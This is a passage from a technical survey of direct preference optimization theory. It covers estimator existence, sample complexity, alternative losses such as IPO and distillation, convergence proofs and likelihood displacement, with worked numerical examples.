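AuxDPO's gain over DPO was much larger when the training and test data differed. DPO trained on UltraFeedback did worse than the untrained model in five of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list separately, including law (23.61 against 27.25) and history (32.55 against 38.06). AuxDPO improved on the untrained model in all ten.

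If a limited model family holds DPO back, AuxDPO's advantage should be greatest when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues varied the trainable share of the model from a quarter to all of it, and also trained only the last block or a small adapter inside that block. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the most restricted settings, which fits this explanation. But they did not vary the constraint on δ, so the experiments can't show whether that constraint is responsible for the gains. The auxiliary numbers could also help in a simpler way, by absorbing labels that would otherwise distort the model.

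### Why higher accuracy does not show recovery

AuxDPO's accuracy is a good reason to consider using it, but it is not evidence that the method finds π*. If π* is outside the model family, no method can find it within that family, and the right comparison is between the penalized value of the learned policy and the highest penalized value that any policy in the family achieves. Calculating that highest value requires the true reward behind the UltraFeedback labels, which nobody knows.

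Accuracy also leaves out the penalty. A policy can score higher than π* on a measure of quality by moving further from the reference than β is meant to allow. In the example with F, G and H, the policy that DPO learns from G–H comparisons alone has a higher mean reward (1.750) than π* (1.575) or the best policy in the family. But its penalized value is 1.092, below both π*'s 1.309 and the 1.154 of the best policy in the family.

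Gopalan and colleagues made the training pairs for the MMLU-Pro test by labelling the correct answer as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser, so the correct answer wins every time. As with the rule-based labels in the study of cultural attitudes, no finite true reward would produce these labels, so there is no π* for DPO or AuxDPO to recover.

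## How much preference data is enough

The recovery theorem assumes that the developer minimizes the population loss, but a real dataset gives only an estimate of that loss. With few labels, the estimate may have no minimum, even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy family contains π*.

### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose n people compare A and B, and k of them choose B. If d is B's reward minus A's, the log-likelihood is

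k log σ(d) + (n − k) log(1 − σ(d)).

With 73 wins in 100, the likelihood peaks at d = log(73/27) = 0.995, close to the true value of 1. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is 1/√(np(1−p)), or about 0.23 for n = 100 and p = 0.73. A 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44.

If B wins every comparison, the log-likelihood reduces to n log σ(d), which rises towards zero as d grows, so no finite d maximizes it. In the running example, where people choose B over A 73.1% of the time, one label is always unanimous, three labels all agree 41% of the time, five agree 21% of the time and ten agree 4% of the time. Stronger preferences need more labels to make unanimity this unlikely. For C and A, ten labels all agree 28% of the time.

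Azar and colleagues point out that the penalty can have no effect when there are few labels. Even if 80% of people prefer y to y', a few labels can easily all favour y, and the observed log-odds are then infinite. The optimal policy divides the log-odds by β, the strength of the penalty, but infinity divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the fitted policy gives y' a probability of zero.

With more than two responses, whether a finite estimate exists depends on the win graph, which has an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when following the arrows can take you from any response to any other. Otherwise, the responses split into two groups, one of which never lost to the other. Raising every reward in that group by the same amount leaves comparisons within each group unchanged and never makes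 the fit worse. If the groups have been compared, the fit keeps improving as those rewards rise, so no finite estimate is best. Ford's condition is stricter than the coverage condition, which requires only that comparisons link the responses, whoever wins.

In the running example, suppose each of the three pairs gets one label. The arrows connect every response to every other only if the three labels form a cycle, which happens 12.7% of the time. The estimate then gives all three responses the same reward, so it doesn't show which one is best. Without a cycle, there is no finite estimate.

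More labels per pair solve the problem quickly when there are few responses. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that if the comparisons link m responses and each compared pair has at least L labels, a finite estimate exists with probability at least

1 − m(m−1)(κ/(1+κ))^L,

where κ is e raised to the largest difference in reward. For the running example, this guarantees 52% with 20 labels per pair and 98.9% with 50.

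A similar condition applies to policies built on features, for which the DPO loss takes the form of logistic regression. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* cites a 1984 result by Albert and Anderson for logistic regression. No finite estimate exists if some change in the parameters favours the recorded winner in at least one comparison and the loser in none. The more parameters a model has relative to labels, the easier it is to find such a change.

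### One label per pair

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the common case of one label per pair. They give the policy one parameter per response and assume that no response appears in two comparisons. The loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero, but no policy with finite parameters reaches zero. As the loss approaches zero, the gap in implicit reward between each winner and its loser goes to infinity. This happens for every β, though a larger β can slow it down.

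The loss approaches zero whenever the losers' probabilities shrink fast enough relative to the winners', even if the winners stay unlikely. Suppose the data compare four responses in two separate pairs and leave out a fifth, and the reference policy gives each of the five a probability of 0.2. At β = 1, a policy that gives each winner 0.0005, each loser 10⁻¹² and the fifth response about 0.999 has a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If people prefer each recorded winner 73.1% of the time, this policy's average loss on new labels for the same pairs would be about 5.4, against 0.582 for π*.

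Fisch and colleagues also study a model whose responses share parameters. The model gives each word a score, and a text's probability depends only on how many times each word appears in it. For example, suppose the vocabulary is "the", "red", "old" and "car", every text has three words, the reference is uniform, and the only label marks "the red car" as preferred to "the old car". Training raises the score of "red" by some amount s and lowers the score of "old" by s.

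| s | Loss at β = 1 | "the red car" | "the old car" | "red red red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 2.1% | 0.28% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 75% |

In the example, the preferred text gains a little probability at first, then loses nearly all of it to a text that repeats the one word on which the pair differed. Fisch and colleagues prove a general version, in which an upper bound on the preferred text's probability falls at every step. A language model is much more complicated, so the example shows only that this can happen while the loss falls.

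### What consistency requires

For any fixed policy, the average loss on the data converges to the population loss as the number of labels grows. This doesn't guarantee consistency, because training selects a policy using those labels and may select one whose loss on them is misleadingly low.

The usual proof requires uniform convergence, which means that the largest difference g between the loss on the data and the population loss, over all policies in the family, shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. If the family contains π*, the fitted policy's loss on the data is no higher than that of π*, so its population loss is within 2g of the minimum. By Pinsker's inequality, its average squared error in preference probabilities is at most g. If the comparisons also determine a single policy, the fitted policy converges to π* as g shrinks to zero.

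This argument requires bounded rewards. For one pair with true preference probability p and observed win rate p̂, the expected and empirical losses at a reward difference of d differ by (p − p̂)d, so even a small sampling error can produce a large gap if d is unbounded. With a fixed set of pairs, the estimate still converges because each win rate converges to its true probability, but proofs for large families usually assume bounded rewards.

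The family can grow with the data if it grows slowly enough. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) proves consistency as the number of items grows, even when people compare any two items only a limited number of times. The method adds a small amount to the win counts to keep the estimates finite. The proof requires that the spread in the items' strengths grow slowly and that any two items share a fixed fraction of the others as common opponents, so each item's score rests on more comparisons as the number of items grows.

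In preference data for language models, by contrast, a new comparison usually brings a new prompt and two new responses, so a separate parameter for each response would add two unknowns per label. The same difficulty arose with the drivers' baselines in the study of prescription drugs and road crashes. Rafailov and colleagues cite Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) for consistency, but that paper concerns the Bradley-Terry model itself, where each item has its own score.

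A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so it doesn't need more of them for each new prompt, but it may have 8 billion parameters and fewer than 100,000 comparisons to learn from. If it can fit any set of labels, its loss on the data can fall to nearly zero. No policy's population loss can fall below the entropy of people's choices, which is 0.510 in the running example. The difference g is then at least 0.510, and uniform convergence fails for the family as a whole. The fitted policy may still be good if training reaches only well-behaved members of the family, but we can't prove that with the consistency argument.

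### Bounds on the error in preference probabilities

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a simple bound for a finite family Π that contains a policy with the true preference probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in the fitted policy's preference probabilities is at most

4 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies and n the number of independent labels. The paper's likelihood leaves out the reference policy, but the proof uses only the probabilities that each policy implies for the labels, so the bound applies to DPO as well.

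The proof compares each policy's likelihood with the true policy's. A policy with a mean squared error of ε matches or exceeds the true policy's likelihood with probability at most e^(−nε/4). If ε is above the bound, this probability is less than δ/|Π|, so the probability that any such policy matches or exceeds the true policy's likelihood is at most δ.

With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, the bound is 0.0067, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 8 percentage points. With a trillion policies, the error rises only to 11 points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. Halving the error requires four times as many labels.

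For a large network the logarithm is no longer small. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) possible settings. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points would then take about 35 trillion labels. With the 92,900 comparisons in the Reddit summarization dataset, the bound on the squared error is about 3.8 million, which is useless because a squared error in a probability can't exceed 1. Developers train useful models on datasets of this size, so the bound must greatly overstate how much data they need. It counts every possible setting of the parameters, including the vast majority that training never comes near.

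Wills and colleagues drop the assumption that the family contains the right policy. For scores clipped to lie between −B and B, they bound the excess loss by three parts: the approximation term, the triangle-curl term I/24, and an estimation term

8ℜ + 2M √(log(2/α)/(2n)), where M = log(1 + e^(2B)).

Here 1 − α is the confidence level and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the family's scores can follow random signs on n examples. Only the estimation term shrinks with more data. A larger network reduces the approximation term but can increase ℜ, and the theorem does not determine the best network size for a given n.

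With B = 1, 95% confidence and 10,000 labels, the last part of the estimation term is 0.058. Even if every other term is zero, the square-root inequality that links excess loss to contextual preference accuracy then guarantees only that accuracy is within 0.34 of its maximum. The untrained model in the running example is already within 0.281. With a million labels, the guaranteed gap falls to 0.11 under the same assumption.

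### From preference probabilities to the policy

A small error in a preference probability can cause a large error in reward. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.04 in log-odds. Near 99%, the logistic curve is almost flat, so estimating 99.9% instead of 99% raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. Dividing this error by β and exponentiating it gives the error in the policy's odds between the two responses, which is a factor of 10 at β = 1 and 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1.

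Error in the estimated reward difference matters most when two responses are nearly equally good. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either response, and the better one has 0.1 more reward. With 100 labels comparing them, the standard error of the difference is 0.20. An estimate one standard error too low would be −0.1, which wrongly ranks the worse response higher.

| β | Correct probability of the better response | Fitted probability | Loss in penalized value |
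|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.046 |

When the reward errors are small, the loss in penalized value is approximately the variance of the reward error across the policy's responses, divided by 2β. That variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of preference pairs, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(βn). A weaker penalty (smaller β) therefore requires more data to reach the same loss.

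*Beyond RLHF* uses its bound on preference probabilities to bound the KL divergence between the target policy and the fitted one. The KL bound is proportional to ln(|Π|/δ)/n, multiplied by a coverage constant and divided by the square of a parameter that plays the role of β. It also includes a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because preference probabilities barely change with reward differences where the logistic curve is flat.

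### DPO and two-stage RLHF with limited data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when rewards and log-probabilities are linear in known features, with d_R features for the reward model and d_P for the policy. They assume that each family contains the right answer and that the developer solves every optimization exactly. They measure how far the policy's expected reward, not counting the penalty, falls below the best possible.

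Up to constants, logarithms and coverage factors, the statistical error is √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. The bound for each method also includes a term of up to β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference. More data doesn't shrink this term, because even a perfect fit returns π* rather than the policy that maximizes reward.

With 1,000 features for each model and β = 0.1, the rates are as follows.

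| Labels | RLHF, √(d_R/n) | DPO, d_P/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.316 | 1.000 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a rate of 1 guarantees nothing. The crossing point is only a rough guide because the constants are omitted.

When the reward and policy families match, RLHF and DPO return the same policy, so both upper bounds apply to it and the smaller one is more useful. The table therefore doesn't show that RLHF is better for small datasets and DPO for large ones. Shi and colleagues likewise note that when the reward and policy models are linear in the same features of the whole response, the two methods need the same amount of data. The comparison by Nika and colleagues is more informative when d_R and d_P differ. If the developer sets β to about √(d_P/n), DPO's rate becomes √(d_P/n), and the method with fewer features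 has the better rate. However, β then changes with the size of the dataset, which makes sense for maximizing reward but not for recovering a fixed π*.

Shi and colleagues look for a difference between learning a reward model and learning a policy when the model writes one token at a time. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can use this through a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The policy has to learn the value of the first token, which also depends on how the reference policy is likely to continue. This dependence mixes all d features together, so the policy's weights no longer show that the reward depends on only k of them.

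They prove that the mean squared error in reward differences on the compared pairs is at most of order √(k log d/n) for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. Ignoring constants, with d = 4,096, k = 10 and 10,000 labels, these rates are 0.09 for the reward model and 0.41 for DPO, so RLHF has the smaller error. With a million labels, they are 0.009 and 0.004, and the bounds no longer show which method has the smaller error. They guarantee an advantage for RLHF only when n is below d²/(k log d), or about 200,000 labels here. The corresponding bounds on the penalized value guarantee one only up to about 15,000 labels, ignoring factors that depend on the geometry of the data.

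To test the prediction, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, either as a reward model or with DPO. They did this separately for labels of which response was better and which was safer. The reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label as the number of comparisons fell. This agrees with the theorem but does not test its explanation, since nobody knows whether the true reward depends on only a few features. The two versions also score text differently, which alone could affect how well they generalize.

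### Stopping early and limiting the rewards

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the rewards diverge. The gradient from a unanimous pair shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so the reward gap usually grows slowly, and stopping early leaves it finite. However, the stopping time then partly determines the strength of regularization, which β is meant to control, and one stopping time has to suit every pair. Fisch and colleagues argue from their word-count model that pairs of similar texts degrade faster than pairs of very different ones, so a developer who stops in time for the similar pairs may underfit the rest.

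Choosing when to stop training is also difficult, because a lower loss does not always mean better responses. Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was worse than another checkpoint from the same run.

Clipping limits the implicit rewards, and many of the theorems above assume such a limit. With a limit of 2 in either direction, a single label for B over A pushes the fitted reward gap to its maximum of 4, and the model predicts that people choose B 98.2% of the time instead of 73.1%. The estimate is finite, but the developer's choice of limit determines it. A tighter limit gives a less extreme estimate but excludes π* if the true reward differences are larger than the limit allows.

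Adding imaginary labels works better for small samples. If the developer adds half a win to each side, one win in one comparison becomes 1.5 wins against 0.5, with log-odds of 1.10, and the log-odds for 73 wins in 100 barely change. This biases the estimates towards indifference, though the bias shrinks as each pair gets more real labels. If each pair has only one label, adding more pairs doesn't reduce the bias.

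### Replacing the logistic loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the policy finite log-odds for any set of labels. On a single pair with observed win rate p̂, its squared loss is lowest when the log of the ratio of the policy's odds to the reference odds equals (2p̂ − 1)/(2τ). If one response always wins and the reference is uniform, IPO gives that response probability 0.622 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, while DPO gives it probability 1 for every β.

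Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses with one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top response, however strong the penalty, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They also report that DPO drives to zero the probability of any response that never wins. This follows from the loss if the response has lost a comparison, but the dataset they print for this result contains no comparison with that response, so the loss would not depend on it.

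IPO keeps the solution finite, but it has drawbacks beyond changing the objective. Its target margin for a pair with unanimous labels is the same after one label as after a thousand, so more evidence can't strengthen the fitted preference. Fisch and colleagues found that adding a consistent label can even weaken a preference. Suppose y₂ is labelled better than y₁, and y₃ better than y₂. Adding a label that prefers y₃ to y₁ should strengthen the case for y₃, but it reduces the fitted gap between y₃ and y₁ by a third. The squared loss pushes every winning margin towards the same size, so the new label shrinks this gap, which was twice that size.

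### Using a reward model after all

Unlike direct preference optimization, reward distillation uses an explicit reward model, but it also avoids reinforcement learning. The developer fits a reward model to the preferences, then trains the policy on pairs of responses to minimize the squared error between its implicit reward differences and the reward model's. Fisch and colleagues prove that if these pairs cover every possible response and the policy family is unrestricted, this recovers the optimal policy for that reward. The distillation pairs don't need preference labels, so the developer can use as many as the reward model can score.

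*Beyond RLHF* proposes a version of DPO that replaces each recorded winner with the reward model's predicted probability. If the reward model predicts that 73.1% of people prefer B to A, the loss has its minimum at log-odds of 1, as it would with unlimited labels. But if the prediction is wrong, the policy learns the error. The reward model is also trained on single labels, so it can become overconfident unless the developer regularizes it or stops its training early. Azar and colleagues suggest that underfitting the reward model in this way is one reason why two-stage RLHF often resists overfitting better than DPO.

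The evidence for using a reward model is fairly strong. *Beyond RLHF* reports how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones on the Reddit summarization task.

| Method | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Direct likelihood with an explicit KL penalty | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Two-stage RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% |

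The penalty alone helped only a little, although it roughly halved the divergence from the reference model. The experiment doesn't isolate sample efficiency, because RLHF also generates new responses during training, which improves coverage.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation when the labels are misleading. They relabelled the summarization data with a reward model that served as the truth, then selected 30,000 comparisons, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, compared with 61% in the relabelled data as a whole. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. The gain was small on ordinary helpfulness data, where an ensemble version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

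### Pessimism

Pessimistic methods choose policies that do well under every reward function consistent with the data. Fisch and colleagues' ensemble does this with five reward models trained on subsets that favour long summaries to different degrees. It performed best when the training labels favoured short summaries, but the design relied on knowing in advance which bias to guard against. They also tried a version that needs less computation, which adds the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) to the DPO loss. This makes the optimum finite for a unanimous pair, but the reward gap then depends on the strength of the added term, not on how strongly people prefer the winner. In their experiments it did no better than distillation.

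PEPO, the 2026 ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, takes the lowest probability that any of its policies assigns to a response. It also reduces each estimated reward difference by as much as two extra losses would lower the observed log-odds. This reduction is about 0.07 for 73 wins in 100 comparisons, and it shrinks as labels accumulate.

With N comparisons, the bound on PEPO's shortfall is the smaller of two expressions, one proportional to 1/√N and the other to 1/(βN). Nika and colleagues found these two rates for RLHF and DPO, and PEPO's guarantee combines them. Both expressions grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that no method using a fixed dataset can avoid this growth.

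One drawback of PEPO is that each policy in the ensemble learns from only a fraction of the comparisons, and using more than two policies made the results worse for two of the models tested. Generation is also slower, because every policy has to score the text. The exact version proposes whole responses and rejects many of them, which takes longest when the policies disagree, so the main experiments approximate it by combining the policies token by token. PEPO also produces an ensemble and a sampling rule instead of a single trained model, so it suits the last step of training better than an intermediate one.

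## Whether training reaches the optimum

Finally, the recovery theorem assumes that training returns a global minimizer of the loss. In practice, developers run gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and they stop after a limited number of steps. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024) studies models whose loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, because this is closer to how developers train. So it matters whether gradient descent moves toward the optimum and how good the policy is if training stops before reaching it.

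### A convex loss inside a non-convex model

For a pair of responses, let u be the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, and let p be the probability that people prefer the first. As a function of u, the average loss on the pair has slope σ(u) − p and curvature σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The curvature is always positive, so the loss is convex in u, and its minimum is at the preference log-odds, u = log(p/(1−p)). If each response has its own parameter, or if rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, u is linear in the parameters. The loss is then convex in the parameters too, so every local minimum is a global one.

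With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters. The smallest example has two layers with one parameter each, so that u = ab. If the true difference is 1, the settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both reach the minimum loss of 0.582. Halfway between them, at a = b = 0, the loss is 0.693, which is impossible for a convex function. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient descent starting exactly at that point never moves, although almost any small perturbation would let it escape.

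For smooth losses in general, Yang and colleagues note only that gradient descent reaches a point where the slope is below a small ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². That point may not be a minimum.

### The fading gradient

A single label for the first response pushes u upwards with strength σ(−u), which is 0.5 at u = 0, 0.119 at u = 2 and 0.0067 at u = 5. Yang and colleagues argue that this weakening can trap a policy that starts out strongly favouring the worse response. In the earlier example with D and E, the reference produces D 90% of the time, although people prefer E. The policy doesn't produce both equally often until u reaches 2.197, where each label for E pushes with a strength of only 0.1.

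If E always wins, the slope shrinks as u grows but never reaches zero, so u keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With one parameter per response and very small steps, the time needed to reach u is proportional to u + e^u − 1, which is 152 for u = 5 and about 22,000 for u = 10. If E wins 73.1% of the time, training stops at u = 1, which gives π*.

Close to the optimum, training takes longer to fit stronger preferences accurately, because its speed depends on the curvature p(1−p). If each step changes u by the slope at that point, an error in u halves in about 3 steps when p is 0.731 but in about 70 steps when p is 0.99.

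### Proofs of convergence

Several papers prove linear convergence, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO* (NeurIPS 2025) proves it for gradient descent on a finite dataset in the realizable case, such as when the reward is linear in representations of the prompt and the response. The proof does not assume that the model can adjust each response's score independently. The paper also proves that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones, which is closer to recovering π* than convergence of the loss alone.

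The rate in that paper depends on how evenly the prompt representations vary, on the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, and on how many comparisons the most-compared response takes part in. In the running example, with one parameter per response and β = 1, the curvature near π* ranges from 0.136 in the flattest direction to 0.197 in the steepest if the three pairs are equally common. If 99% of comparisons are between A and B and 1% between B and C, it ranges from 0.003 to 0.390. Because the steepest direction limits the step size, the error in the flattest direction takes about 92 steps to halve with the unbalanced data, compared with less than one step with the balanced data. A weakly connected comparison graph therefore slows training as well as making the estimates noisier.

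Nika and colleagues prove that the DPO loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition when the policy is linear in known features and its parameters stay within a fixed limit. Under this condition, the squared norm of the gradient is at least a constant positive multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum, so gradient descent cannot stall on a flat region far above the minimum.

Choosing pairs during training can speed up convergence further. In the tabular case with exact gradients, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove linear convergence with uniformly sampled pairs and quadratic convergence with their own sampler. Quadratic convergence means the error is roughly squared at each step, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) finds that a larger β speeds convergence, which makes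 sense because π* is then closer to the starting point. But raising β also changes the target. The paper's case for favouring pairs with large reward differences is weaker because it compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove faster training.

None of these proofs covers a language model with all its layers in training. Reaching the minimum is also not enough if the policy family lacks π*, since the counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues assumes exact minimization of the population loss.

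### Likelihood displacement

The average log-probability of the preferred responses can be lower at the end of training than at the start, even though the loss has fallen. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so the loss falls even when both become less likely, as long as the dispreferred response's probability falls by a larger factor.

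They showed the effect in a simple setting, where a model reads a statement and answers with one token whether it agrees. After a round of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point.

| Model | Preferred over | Before | Lowest | Opposite answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
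| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In rows where no opposite answer gained, the probability went mostly to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The other rows show what Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement.

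In their explanation, the model's last layer holds a vector for each token and scores a token by multiplying its vector with the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the winner's vector minus the loser's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what makes them negative, and the difference can point towards "Yes". *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that the effect of a single DPO step depends on the starting probabilities and the geometry of the outputs.

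A toy model reproduces the effect. Suppose one parameter s adds 2s to the score of "Yes", subtracts s from the score of "No", and subtracts 2s from the score of "Never". The only label ranks "No" above "Never".

| s | Loss at β = 1 | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.531 | 0.449 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.959 | 0.040 | 0.001 |

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each response and compute the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), which is the inner product of the winner's and loser's sums minus the squared length of the winner's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses as similar. The analysis treats every hidden state as a free parameter, which is a large simplification, but the score identified the harmful pairs in real datasets. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct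 to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

### A detour, or the destination

The winner's probability can fall temporarily on the way to π*. Suppose the toy model has a second parameter t, which raises only the score of "No". Suppose also that people prefer "No" to both "Never" and "Yes", with log-odds of 1 each, and that 95% of the comparisons are between "No" and "Never" and 5% are between "No" and "Yes". If training adjusts s much faster than t, it passes through the following stages.

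| Stage | Loss | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| s has settled, t has not moved | 0.642 | 0.236 | 0.717 | 0.048 |
| End (π*) | 0.582 | 0.020 | 0.939 | 0.041 |

Stopping at the middle stage would leave a policy that gives the wrong answer nearly five times as often as the untrained one. More training fixes this, but only because some comparisons include "Yes". Without them, any s and t that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, and the policy may never recover. The single-prompt runs that preferred "No" to "Never" have this problem because their label does not compare "No" with "Yes".

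In other cases π* itself gives the winner a lower probability than the reference does. By the closed form, every response whose true reward is below β log Z(x) is less likely under π* than under the reference. In the running example at β = 1, that threshold is 1.027 and B's reward is 1, so B becomes slightly less likely, although people usually prefer it to A. If 90% of the comparisons are between A and B and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the winners' average log-probability is 0.19 lower under π* than under the reference, so recovering π* exactly would count as likelihood displacement.

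So a falling probability is not enough to diagnose a failure. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, when models that handle images and text were trained with DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means that the preferred response is still more likely than under the reference, so this fall from a peak is not displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense. The gap of 27 is more worrying, because it implies that only about one person in 500 billion would choose the rejected response.

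*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) rebalances the updates to the winning and losing responses. Across four models, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, this often kept the winner's probability up while lowering the loser's. This helps against catastrophic displacement, but a method that always keeps the winner's probability up would miss π* whenever π* requires that probability to fall.

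### What a nearly minimal loss guarantees

Suppose training ends with a loss that exceeds the lowest possible value by ε. Wills and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall in contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often people's choices agree with the direction in which the policy has moved the odds:

shortfall ≤ √(2ε).

The proof first bounds the accuracy lost on a single pair. If people prefer the first response with probability p and the policy implies q, accuracy falls only when p and q are on opposite sides of one half, and it falls by |2p − 1|, which is at most 2|p − q|. By Pinsker's inequality, |p − q| is at most the square root of half the excess loss on the pair. Averaging over pairs gives the result, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

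An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows a shortfall of up to √0.02, or about 0.14. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires an excess below 0.00005. The bound can't be much tighter in general. For example, if people prefer the first response of every pair 57% of the time and the policy has moved the odds very slightly toward the second, the excess loss is 0.0098 and the shortfall is 0.14.

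The same excess loss does less harm when preferences are clearer. In the running example, ranking the most easily confused pair the wrong way adds at least 0.111 to the excess loss on that pair, or 0.037 to the average if the three pairs are equally common. Any policy with an average excess loss below 0.037 therefore has the highest possible accuracy.

The minimum in this inequality is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, and a developer with one label per pair cannot measure it. Wills and colleagues also add the optimization error to their bound for limited data, so stopping training early loosens the guarantee, just as a small dataset does.

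### From the loss to the probabilities

Yang and colleagues bound something closer to the policy itself, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Let ε be the gap between the training loss and the lowest training loss in the family. The root-mean-square error in the log-ratios, compared with the best policy in the family, is then at most

√(2ε/(β²κ₀)).

Here κ₀ is the smallest value of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) over the pairs, where u comes from that best policy. The bound is stated for the paper's own loss, which subtracts a fixed margin from u, but the argument also covers DPO, where the margin is zero. The bound requires κ₀ > 0, so σ(u) cannot be 0 or 1 for any pair.

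In the running example, κ₀ is 0.105, from the comparison of C with A. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.44 at β = 1, a factor of about 1.5 in the odds between two responses. At β = 0.1, the bound is 4.4, a factor of nearly 80.

Yang and colleagues call the condition that κ₀ be positive mild, because finite parameters always satisfy it. But the bound on the error grows as κ₀ shrinks. If one pair has a fitted gap of 27, as in the *ACPO* experiment, κ₀ is about 2 × 10⁻¹² and the bound is about 100,000. If the labels are unanimous, there may be no finite best policy.

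The bound does not depend on the number of pairs N, but its proof requires the loss gap to be below a threshold proportional to 1/N. The proof also assumes that the curvature near the optimum is never below its value at the optimum, which isn't quite true. For example, on a single pair with p = 0.731 and a loss gap of 0.01, the error can be 0.33, which exceeds the bound of 0.32. For neural networks, the bound holds only approximately, and only for small enough gaps. The error on an individual pair can be √N times the average.

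### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that standard losses, including DPO's, give no useful guarantee on the ranking error for the kinds of functions that neural networks compute. The ranking error is the probability that the model scores the less preferred response higher. For DPO the score is the implicit reward, so apart from ties the ranking error is one minus contextual preference accuracy. The calibration inequality seems to provide the guarantee that they rule out.

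The theorem applies to families of scoring functions that can rank any given pair correctly, include the function that scores everything zero, and are equicontinuous. Equicontinuous here means that for any small number e, some prompt has two responses whose scores differ by less than e under every function in the family. Near-synonyms are the natural example.

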